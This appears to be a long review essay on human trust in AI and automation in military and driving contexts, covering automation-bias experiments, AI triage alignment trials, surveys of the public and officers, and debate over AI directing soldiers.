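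The experiment supports this conjecture only weakly. With ten drivers, only a large difference in ratings would be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a preference for warnings over automatic braking. The drivers may also have disliked blocked steering because it didn't work well. The difference between three crashes and one could easily be chance, but it gave them no reason to prefer blocked steering. Inagaki and Sheridan write that interventions prevented accidents better than warnings in both situations, but these lane-change counts don't show that.

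Surprise could also explain the ratings. Drivers could see the car that braked in front of them but not the one in their blind spot, so the steering stopped working for no visible reason. Inagaki and colleagues concluded that drivers accepted a takeover as long as it could not surprise them. A second conference paper, *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006), reports that participants did not always appreciate an intervention when they did not understand its purpose, even though it had greatly reduced accidents.

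Researchers could separate the two explanations by having a car block a lane change when the driver can see the danger, and brake for a pedestrian the driver can't see. If drivers accepted the block and disliked the braking, seeing the reason would matter more to them than whether the machine was helping or blocking them.

The simulated computer also never misread the traffic or the driver, so nobody experienced a false intervention. False interventions can greatly outnumber correct ones on real roads, which might make drivers less willing to accept even automatic braking.

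In *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008) tested soft protection, which made the steering wheel slightly heavier. Itoh reports in *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* that drivers crashed in 18 of 40 encounters without help, 4 of 40 with a warning and 2 of 40 with soft protection. In the most dangerous of the four situations, all ten encounters without help ended in a crash, compared with four with a warning and none with soft protection.

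Itoh suggests that the remaining crashes happened because drivers misunderstood why the wheel had stiffened. They could see one car in the mirror, while another was hidden in the blind spot. A driver who thought the wheel had stiffened because of the visible car, and judged that car to be far enough away, would steer into the hidden one despite the resistance. Soft protection therefore works best if the driver can tell what triggered it. Other researchers tried turning the side mirror to show the blind spot, which helped drivers notice a hidden car, but Itoh writes that nobody had yet tested whether it would also prevent this misunderstanding.

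### Identifying aircraft with advice

Experiments on advice measure how readily people give up their own judgement when nothing forces them to. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Participants identified whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then judged ten more aircraft with some features obscured and seven or ten seconds for each.

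In most rounds, participants then received advice, which they were told came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. They also decided at random whether the advice would be right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched more often for a human than for an AI when the adviser had been extensively tested, but more often for an AI when the adviser was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect even an unfinished algorithm to make fewer mistakes than an inexperienced person.

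The chance that people changed their answer on an AI's advice also depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. It was 20% for those with the least background, rose to a peak of 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate their understanding. However, the estimate for those with the most background is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI fully correctly.

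Switching also differs from automation bias because it includes changing a wrong answer to a right one. The average participant got 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing does no worse on average by taking advice, even if the advice is random.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country study who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

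| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in which they switched, according to the paper's tables | 14% | 23% |
| Rounds in which they switched, according to its text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice in easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice in easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The paper doesn't explain why it gives two sets of switching rates, but in both sets the cadets switched about 60% as often as the public. The cadets were also less than half as likely to follow wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. After adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the estimates for only the rounds in which the AI was wrong are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4–12.1% and 15.0–21.3%,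 do not overlap.

This difference is impressive because the cadets probably had more chances to be misled. They were right more often to begin with, and wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues interpret them as algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups showed far more of it than automation bias. But each cadet had five easier rounds, and an AI gave the advice in 44% of rounds, so about 519 easier rounds had AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to match it. By that definition, a cadet who was right, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as rejecting correct advice.

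If so, most of the apparent aversion may be agreement. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may also keep their answers out of confidence in them rather than distrust of the machine. They cite the Vincennes as an example of aversion, but Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner.

It is unclear why the cadets did better when the advice was wrong. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may have helped, but neither background in AI nor trust in it significantly predicted who followed wrong advice in the adjusted analysis. The groups also differed in that men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public sample, and the public took the test three years earlier, in 2022. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and fewer than half of the 529 invited completed the survey.

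One result does suggest that the cadets weighed the evidence they had. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in training. Comparable members of the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Neither group switched significantly more often for an AI adviser than for a human one.

Although the experiment was recent, the researchers prepared the advice themselves and labeled it as coming from an "AI algorithm", so they did not test recent AI. A current model could explain its identification and answer questions about it, which might make its mistakes easier to catch or more convincing.

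### Following random advice and a faulty robot

People deferred to the machine more often in a simulated drone war. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. They then showed them eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

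The robot agreed or disagreed at random. It had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, but they never learned whether any answer was correct.

| | University experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

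In the nine-country study, random advice would have contradicted people about half the time. If nearly all the switches came in those rounds, people switched in a little under half of the disagreements. The higher rates in the drone experiments may be due to the harder task, the talking robot or the lack of practice rounds with feedback, but the studies can't show which.

The machine's physical presence and human appearance made little difference. In the university experiment, it didn't matter whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. In the online experiment, people deferred to a humanoid robot in 67.9% of disagreements, and to a plain machine that displayed its answers as text in 65.1%. Participants were more likely to change their answers if they thought the robot was intelligent, which suggests that they were not just being polite.

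Holbrook and colleagues thought that participants might have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them so often, but that would have been difficult in 12 rounds. Someone who is right 65% of the time would disagree with a 90%-accurate robot in 38% of rounds, or between four and five times out of 12. The random robot disagreed about six times. The participants did trust the robot too much, but its disagreements gave them little evidence of that.

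In a 2016 experiment, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide each of 26 participants through a building, then filled the building with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarms. All 26 followed the robot in the apparent emergency, even though half of them had just watched it navigate badly. The sample was small, but the result makes it unlikely that fewer than about 89% of similar people would do the same.

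In smaller follow-up studies, the only way the team found to stop people from following the robot was to have it make mistakes during the emergency itself. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that some participants still followed it then, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture. They may have done so because they knew they were in no danger or thought that following the robot was part of the experiment, and neither reason would apply to a crew under fire.

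Taking the machine away may not restore a person's own judgement. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a report of three experiments, found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of error after they lost its help, and that they extended the bias to ambiguous cases. A crew that turns off a faulty system may therefore need retraining before its members can serve as an independent check.

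### Why people both over-rely and refuse

When a person and an adviser choose between two answers and disagree, it makes sense for the person to switch if the adviser is more likely to be right, assuming that their errors are independent. Suppose the person is right 65% of the time and the adviser 80% of the time. When they disagree, the adviser is right in about 68% of cases, so the person should switch. If the adviser is only guessing, it is right in 35% of disagreements, and the person should keep their own answer. People can therefore rely too much on one machine and too little on another without being inconsistent, if they misjudge either the machine's accuracy or their own.

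Holbrook's participants fit this explanation. In the online experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own 2.85. Switching was reasonable given those beliefs, but the belief about the robot was wrong. They had already received a general warning that it could make mistakes, but better information about its accuracy would probably have helped more.

An error reduces people's reliance on a machine only if they think it is relevant to the task at hand. Robinette's participants may have seen the robot's poor navigation in a quiet corridor as irrelevant to an evacuation, whereas a mistake in the smoke was hard to dismiss. F-16 pilots similarly kept trusting Auto-GCAS after faults they could attribute to hardware. A crew can therefore be right to discount an error in one part of a system but wrong to discount one that is likely to recur in combat.

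Self-confidence made people more willing to disagree with the machine. In Holbrook's university experiment, participants who kept their answers when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed them. In the nine-country study, each additional practice round that people got right made them about one percentage point less likely to change their answer on an AI's advice. This is useful as long as people's confidence matches their skill, but an overconfident expert would reject good advice too.

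The effect of time pressure is harder to assess. People in the nine-country study were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch on AI advice in the harder rounds. But in those rounds they had less time and the aircraft were also less visible, so either change could have caused the increase. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked and still deferred to the machine in most disagreements, so people can rely too much on a machine even without time pressure.

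People can also come to depend on a machine that acts earlier than they would. Itoh describes a simulator experiment with 20 drivers that compared two collision alarms. One used a standard stopping-distance formula, and the other sounded when each driver usually braked. When the car ahead braked hardest, distracted drivers crashed in 10 of 200 encounters without an alarm, 3 of 200 with the personalised alarm and none with the standard one.

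The standard alarm prevented more crashes, but drivers seem to have learned to wait for it instead of watching the road. In an earlier experiment that Itoh cites, some drivers who had got used to early alarms braked much later when the alarm failed. With the personalised alarm, drivers braked at about the same time as they did without one.

Which alarm is better depends on how often the alarm fails. Suppose drivers who wait for the standard alarm crash half the time when it doesn't sound, while drivers with the personalised alarm crash no more often than if they had none. The standard alarm would then lead to more crashes overall than the personalised one if it failed in more than about 3% of these emergencies. Auto-GCAS avoids this kind of dependence by acting later than a pilot normally would.

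Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, distinguishes overtrust, wrongly concluding that a system is trustworthy, from overreliance, acting on that conclusion. Drivers use cruise control every day and can relax while it works, so they have enough experience to form an opinion of it and a reason to rely on it. An automatic emergency brake works for a few seconds in a situation that most drivers rarely meet, so a driver might overtrust it but would gain almost nothing by relying on it. The same reasoning suggests that crews are more likely to become dependent on targeting software that saves them work every day than on a ship's automatic firing mode, which they may never use in combat.

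People may also judge a machine's information separately from its moral judgment. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in a military setting, found that participants often questioned whether a robot could understand morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another thought the system was useful for intelligence but not for advice. Those who agreed with the robot gave their own reasons, such as saving more lives, and none described following it blindly.

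This doesn't necessarily contradict the drone experiments, where the robot answered a question of fact about what an image had shown. But that answer largely determined whether people fired. When the robot disagreed with a first identification, participants also reversed their decision about whether to fire the missile in 61.9% of cases in the university experiment and 66.7% in the online one. People may let a machine decide whom they kill if the question is presented to them as one of identification, even if they would never let it judge whether the killing is right.

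A small amount of control can make people more willing to use a machine. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey paid participants for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own judgement and an imperfect algorithm. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, so people seemed to want some control rather than as much as possible.

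Soft protection may appeal to drivers for the same reason, and Inagaki notes that they sometimes prefer it to hard protection even though it prevents fewer errors. The forecasting result suggests that designers could offer operators less than a full override, such as the ability to adjust a protection's timing within safe limits. Operators would make that choice in advance, like setting Aegis doctrine before a deployment. This may not satisfy someone whose controls have just stopped responding, and operators can't slightly adjust a missile launch once the missile has left the ship.

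## Whether service members and the public would delegate to AI

The experiments on advice mostly used questions with a right answer, such as whether an aircraft is friendly, but medics sorting the wounded often face choices without one. If two soldiers need the last unit of blood, experienced medics may disagree about who should get it, and nobody can prove afterwards who was right. F-16 pilots could judge Auto-GCAS by its record, but people can't judge a machine that way in such cases. In the Moment, a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is testing whether medics will delegate these decisions to an AI that sets priorities the way they do.

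DARPA asks whether matching an AI to individual people affects their willingness to delegate in high-stakes fields where experts disagree. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, quote the call by DARPA's In the Moment programme for algorithms that can take on "human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities", so the AI would choose whom to treat without waiting for a medic's approval. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm, which is closer to acceptance than to trust in the usual sense.

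### Copying a medic's priorities

Researchers first give medics a series of triage dilemmas, each designed to bring out one priority. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, measured four in US military medical staff:

- merit focus, or how far a medic takes account of patients' moral responsibility for what happened
- affiliation focus, or how far a medic favours patients from the medic's own unit
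- personal safety, or how much weight medics give to danger to themselves
- search or stay, or whether a medic looks for more casualties or keeps treating the present ones

The next step is to make an AI decide like the medic, or unlike them. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) does this by giving a language model written instructions that define a priority, such as fairness, and describe how someone with a high or low level of it behaves. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, Hu and colleagues ran it five times with the "high" instructions and five times with the "low" ones. To get a high-fairness decision, they gave each option a point for every "high" run that chose it and subtracted a point for every "low" run that did. An option chosen in four "high" runs and one "low" run scores 3.

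Across 62 dilemmas, the best model made the intended choice about half the time without instructions. With instructions and scoring, it did so 83% of the time for high levels and 86% for low ones. The models were small and date from 2023, so current ones would probably do better. But the researchers who wrote the dilemmas also decided which answers counted as fair, and a medic might disagree.

The programme then needs a number for how closely an AI resembles a medic, which it calls the alignment score. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, treat each priority as a probability distribution, because a medic who usually tries to save the most lives will sometimes choose the worst-injured patient instead. They compare the medic's distribution *P* with the AI's distribution *Q* using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

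JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

*M* is the average of the two distributions, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In a simplified example, a medic favours the larger group of casualties in 80% of dilemmas. An AI that does so in 75% of them diverges from the medic by about 0.003, and one that does so in 30% diverges by about 0.19.

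The score compares overall habits, so a good match doesn't guarantee agreement about a particular casualty. For example, a medic and an AI that each favour the larger group half the time could have identical distributions but disagree about every case. The profiles are also rough. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 dilemmas per scenario, but they used about 12 per priority in one trial and six in the next.

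### How much resemblance matters

In the first proper test, 32 medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics judged decisions by AI systems whose priorities matched their own to varying degrees. Resemblance did not significantly predict trust. Cohn and colleagues thought that the dilemmas were unclear, so in the next trial they added an estimate of how badly each patient was hurt and showed participants the options that the AI had rejected. Resemblance then predicted trust and willingness to delegate for one priority, saving the most lives, but not for the other, patients' later quality of life. When the researchers reanalyzed the results using a new way of scoring the priorities, the link appeared for both.

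Researchers who change the scoring after seeing the results are more likely to find a link by chance. The trial by McVay and colleagues is better evidence because it found a link with different priorities. McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and reported results for 64. Participants saw decisions by an AI tuned to resemble them, one tuned to differ and an untuned baseline.

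The correlation between resemblance and trust was 0.22 when the AI matched a single priority and 0.23 when it matched several. Squared, these figures mean that resemblance accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. This may overstate the link, because the researchers picked the most and least similar profiles for each person, and a wider spread tends to raise a correlation. Smith and colleagues found similar correlations, 0.15 and 0.22, in two online groups of civilians with no medical training.

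Yet the military participants chose the matched AI over the baseline in 85% of forced choices. The two results are compatible. If one medic rates the matched AI 3 out of 5 and the baseline 2, and another rates them 5 and 4, both prefer the matched AI, but most of the variation in their ratings comes from how generous each medic is. A forced choice removes that variation. It also counts a slight preference as much as a strong one, so the 85% figure is weak evidence of how much the medics would rely on the AI.

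People's answers to the written dilemmas seem to reflect real priorities. McVay and colleagues report that these answers also predicted what people did in a more realistic virtual-reality emergency, including whom they treated first and whom they evacuated.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own trials with DARPA's methods in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, researchers measured participants' priorities on a computer and then in virtual reality. Participants then reviewed decisions by a "medic" whose priorities either matched theirs or didn't, and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Dstl's account, from March 2026, gives no figures for how many said they would delegate.

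Hiding the AI was a sensible way to measure the effect of resemblance alone, and Cohn and colleagues did the same in their trials. But it makes the answers weak evidence about whether people would delegate to a machine. Smith and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Bigman and Gray that people prefer humans to machines for life-and-death decisions in medicine and the military. They also cite a 2022 study by Candrian and Scherer, which found that people can be more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person. A medic who would delegate to an unnamed colleague might therefore become more or less willing on learning that the colleague was an AI.

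### What the medics did not agree to

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to delegate to an AI should weigh how far it shares their values, how accurate its beliefs are and what actions it can take. In the Moment varied only how far the AI shared people's values, but an AI can closely resemble a medic and still be bad at medicine.

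Suppose two AIs each make the same 100 triage decisions, of which 80 have a right answer and 20 are true dilemmas. The first AI shares the medic's priorities but gets 10% of the clear cases wrong, so it makes eight mistakes. The second gets only 2% of the clear cases wrong, which is one or two mistakes, but settles half of the dilemmas differently from the medic. Those ten disagreements are not mistakes if the dilemmas have no right answer. The second AI is safer for the patients, but a trial of dilemmas alone would favour the first.

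Some medics' priorities are also poor ones for an AI to copy. A medic who favours patients from the same unit may trust an AI that does so too, but the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. The more closely an AI copies a medic, the less useful it is as a check, because it will tend to repeat the medic's errors of judgement. Its main advantage is that it can work when the medic is overwhelmed or absent, so McVay and colleagues suggest using it as an emergency backup or to let a few medics do more.

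The 85% figure comes from choices between a matched AI and a baseline AI, so a medic who wanted neither still counts as preferring one of them. The result could have been the same even if most of the 64 participants would have refused to delegate any triage decision. A third option, "I would decide myself", would have shown how many were willing to delegate at all.

No participant in these trials had to live with a decision they opposed. They reviewed choices about imaginary casualties, and no AI treated one patient while the medic was trying to save another. People who like an AI because it usually agrees with them may react badly on the rare occasions when it doesn't, which is when its authority matters most. The trials also did not account for casualties' own wishes, which might differ from those of the medic the AI copied.

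*Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by Kitware, which worked on the first phase, says that the second phase extends the research to cybersecurity. That field could provide a better test. On a practice network, an AI could cut off a server that an operator wanted to keep running, and researchers could see whether the operator then revoked the AI's authority.

### Reasoning that people can follow and change

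The medics judged only what the AI decided, but people may also care how it reached the decision. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many people want an AI that reasons as they would, and they tested this online with 150 Americans. Participants read about three kinds of AI and were asked to assume that all three were equally accurate. One couldn't explain itself accurately, one explained reasoning that "can feel unfamiliar or foreign", and one explained reasoning designed to mirror that of "a thoughtful, informed person".

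About 87% could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the human-like AI, though that is a low bar. A statistically significant majority preferred it in five of 16 fields, including military targeting and medical allocation. Participants also ranked versions of the three AIs for self-driving cars and for allocating donated kidneys:

1. human-like reasoning that is easy to understand and that users can modify
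2. human-like reasoning that is easy to understand but that users can't modify
3. unfamiliar reasoning that is easy to understand and that users can modify

People wanted to be able to change the AI's reasoning, but they cared more that the reasoning was familiar. This adds to the finding that people are more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm when they can adjust it.

The wording probably favored the human-like AI, since few people would choose "foreign" over "thoughtful". The descriptions also covered any AI that "gives you a recommendation or makes a decision", which combines advice with authority. Someone who wants a targeting system to reason like a person may still want a person to make the decision. The survey also made the large assumption that both systems were equally accurate, so it can't show how many extra mistakes people would accept in exchange for familiar reasoning.

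Smith and colleagues showed 263 civilians triage decisions that matched or opposed the participants' own. They displayed an explanation, put it behind a button, or left it out. They conclude that explanations help most when people already agree with the AI, but their estimates weakly suggest the opposite. Compared with an explanation behind a button, having none multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 0.64 when the decision opposed the participant's own and by about 0.9 when it matched. Both effects could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish whether explanations help people accept decisions they dislike.

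### What the public finds appropriate

Most members of the public will never operate a military AI, so surveys of them measure approval of what others do. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 internet users between late January and early March 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The average ratings in four of the countries were:

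| Use of AI | Britain | Germany | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.40 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.15 | 5.33 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.36 |
| Identifies possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 5.38 |
| Suggests attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.83 | 5.28 |
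| Defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 5.06 |

Approval falls as the uses become more lethal, and falls most when people lose control over lethal force. In Germany, the rating was 0.65 lower for an AI that carries out attacks than for one that suggests them. The corresponding drop for non-lethal uses, from evacuation advice to jamming drones, was only 0.19. Even so, Britain was the only country where the average rating for the autonomous defence system fell below 4, the middle of the scale.

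Respondents disagreed strongly, which these averages don't show. The standard deviation of ratings for the autonomous defence system was 1.97 in the United States and 1.94 in Britain, close to the 2 expected if people had picked ratings at random, so the public is divided rather than lukewarm. About 23% of the British respondents and 33% of the French felt unable to judge that system and gave it no rating.

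The survey has no item on a weapon that fires by itself while a crew watches and can stop it, which is the arrangement armed forces have used longest. Aegis works this way in Auto-Special, and Patriot does in automatic mode. In two of the survey's three lethal items the AI only advises, and in the third it acts "without human intervention". People might rate a supervised weapon much closer to the advisory systems, or they might see little difference between it and full autonomy. The third item also describes a defence system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect an offensive one would have met more principled opposition.

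Americans strongly agreed, with an average of 6.05 out of 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. That principle seems to rule out the autonomous defence system, yet they gave the system an average of 4.31, so some of them must have accepted both. They may have assumed that somebody had approved the system beforehand, or thought less about death when the question mentioned "enemy units". People also tend to agree with broad moral statements in surveys, so their answers about a concrete system are a better guide to what they would tolerate.

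Across all six uses, the best predictor of support was whether people thought AI was generally good for society, followed by how willing they were to see their country use force. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to support overall. It was associated with lower support for the autonomous defence system, but this association was only about a quarter as strong as the one between support and seeing AI as beneficial. Differences between countries accounted for just 5% of the variation in support.

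People who saw AI as more dangerous were slightly more supportive of military AI, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that people who think AI is powerful may not want their own country to go without it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports on an earlier Gallup survey that fits this explanation, conducted with 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. When the question said that other countries were developing AI weapons, 53% supported the United States doing so, and the share who strongly supported it rose from 12% to 25%. But people who support building an AI weapon may not support letting it fire without human approval.

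### What officers trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI that would take part in strategic decisions. He used a conjoint experiment, in which each person rates several imaginary systems with randomly varied features, so that the effect of each feature can be estimated separately.

The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise and when humans kept some control over it. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. International oversight increased their trust, and officers who thought Congress should approve military AI trusted it more. Rank had a limited effect. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. That is reasonable for stated attitudes, but people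 can describe careful conditions in a survey and still follow a machine's advice too readily under pressure.

The sample was small. In a Modern War Institute article that appears to describe the same survey, Lushenko reports nearly 100 usable responses. Each officer judged nine systems, which produced more than 800 ratings. The repeated ratings help show which features mattered to these officers, but they don't increase the number of officers sampled. Lushenko also calls it a convenience sample that doesn't represent the US military. The survey is three years old, and officers have since seen AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran.

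Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that the officers overall doubted the merits of teaming up with machines in a war against a comparably strong opponent. Yet they could approve of using systems they didn't trust, and Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, calls this a serious problem. But approval without trust is dangerous mainly when people can't limit or revoke the machine's authority. The Aegis crew that Scharre watched didn't trust Auto-Special either, but they could stop it with a key.

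Younger service members may not trust AI more than older ones do. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and the philosopher Rob Sparrow, examines the common assumption that cadets will trust AI in future wars. Lushenko cites it as evidence that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. Cadets' attitudes may not match their behaviour, so the West Point experiment on identifying aircraft is a better guide to how they act on an AI's advice.

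Lushenko nevertheless expects his findings about strategy to apply to tactics and campaign planning, partly because British officers at a staff college cited much the same considerations for all three. But the same considerations could lead to different decisions. For example, an officer who values human control might accept a machine that shoots down missiles, where nobody has time to decide, and reject one that recommends starting a war, where leaders may have days.

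### Taking orders from a machine

Asking people whether they trust an AI that works with them leaves out the harder case, in which the AI directs them. Scharre popularised the "centaur", a team in which a human directs machines. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke argue that future teams are more likely to be "minotaurs", in which an AI controls, supervises or commands the humans.

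Lushenko's work with officers comes closest to measuring attitudes to such teams. A summary on CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site, describes what appears to be the same war-college survey. Its scenarios varied both the level of decision and whether a human or a machine oversaw it, from tactical decisions under human oversight to strategic ones under machine oversight. This lets researchers compare officers' trust in human and machine oversight, but an officer who trusts a machine to oversee an operation may not be willing to obey it.

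A survey about obedience would have to describe a particular order, because soldiers might readily follow a machine that tells them to take cover, much as airline pilots must follow TCAS, but refuse one that sends them across open ground to draw fire. It would also have to specify whether a human commander had approved the order, whether the soldiers could ask for reasons, and what would happen if they refused. Many soldiers already obey orders they would not have chosen, because they accept the authority of the person who gives them. If they obeyed a machine because their commander had told them to, they would still be accepting the commander's authority rather than the machine's.

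## Legal and moral arguments over machines in command

Soldiers might obey a machine because their commander told them to, but the commander would still need a good reason to put them under its command. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, think commanders will have one, because they expect teams led by an AI ("minotaurs") to beat teams led by people ("centaurs") and to lose fewer of their own soldiers.

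### Why machines might end up in charge

Sparrow and Henschke expect militaries to form "minotaur" teams, in which AI directs human soldiers, because AI has advanced faster than robotics. The name comes from the monster of Greek myth with a bull's head and a man's body. A computer can combine drone video, satellite images and radio intercepts to rank targets faster than a human staff, but people still have to haul a gun through mud, load it and clear buildings.

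Software already directs people in some civilian jobs. In Amazon's warehouses, it tells workers what to collect and where to find it. It also decides where to store the goods, which have no fixed places, so workers couldn't find them without it. An artillery crew would be in much the same position if it loaded shells for a computer that chose the targets.

A machine could come to command soldiers without anyone giving it formal authority. The US Army has been developing a headset that shows soldiers tactical data, and has asked companies about adding AI that detects targets and predicts what will happen next. If the AI is usually right, a soldier who ignores it puts the squad in danger, so soldiers could come to treat its advice as orders. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that the Phalanx gun and its crew are already a minotaur, a team in which a machine directs humans, because the crew is unlikely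 to contradict the machine. That stretches the idea of command, since Phalanx directs a gun and doesn't set aims for anyone. They accept that the label depends on who and what counts as part of the team. An AI squad leader might answer to a human officer, which would leave people in command while the machine controlled the squad's tasks.

Their moral case starts with commanders' duty to avoid friendly fire and needless risk to their troops. A country fighting for a just cause also has strong reasons to want the more effective force. But the case depends on a forecast that AI command would make troops safer and forces more effective, and the evidence for it comes from warehouses, trucking and games rather than combat. Robots that could work in mud and rubble would also remove much of the reason to have people carry out an AI's plans.

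Soldiers may also resist taking orders from machines. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites Lushenko and Sparrow's finding that US cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed the machines than in teams where machines directed the humans.

### Is it different when a person gives the order?

Sparrow and Henschke consider two objections that don't depend on how well the machine performs. The first comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that people have free will and that others must never treat them merely as tools. A machine that sends someone to die can't show the respect this requires. The second comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that defines freedom as not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power. A machine's power may always be arbitrary because the machine can't take part in giving and answering reasons.

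They reply that human commanders also send soldiers to die. When soldiers enlist, they agree to serve larger purposes, and they are arguably already under the arbitrary power of their superiors.

The reply oversimplifies the problem of arbitrary power. Other people limit an officer's power: soldiers can refuse a clearly unlawful order, a court can try the officer, and a legislature can change the rules. Armies could put similar limits on a machine, for example by naming an officer who must explain its orders and hear complaints about them. The republican objection is therefore a good reason to reject a machine that nobody answers for, but a weak reason to reject all machines in command.

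Consent also complicates the reply, because it depends on how and when soldiers joined. Volunteers who join an army that already uses AI commanders could agree to serve under them. Soldiers who enlisted earlier agreed only to human command, and conscripts agreed to neither.

The reply works better against the Kantian objection. A general who puts a battalion under an AI because fewer soldiers will die has thought about their lives, even if the AI hasn't. But fewer deaths overall don't guarantee that each soldier could accept the arrangement. Suppose 10 of 1,000 soldiers would die under a human commander and 6 under an AI. If the AI spreads the danger evenly, each soldier's risk falls from 1% to 0.6%, and all of them have a reason to prefer it. If five of the six deaths are instead among 100 scouts the AI sends ahead, the scouts' risk rises to 5%. A human commander might choose the same plan,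 but the scouts could ask her why she chose them.

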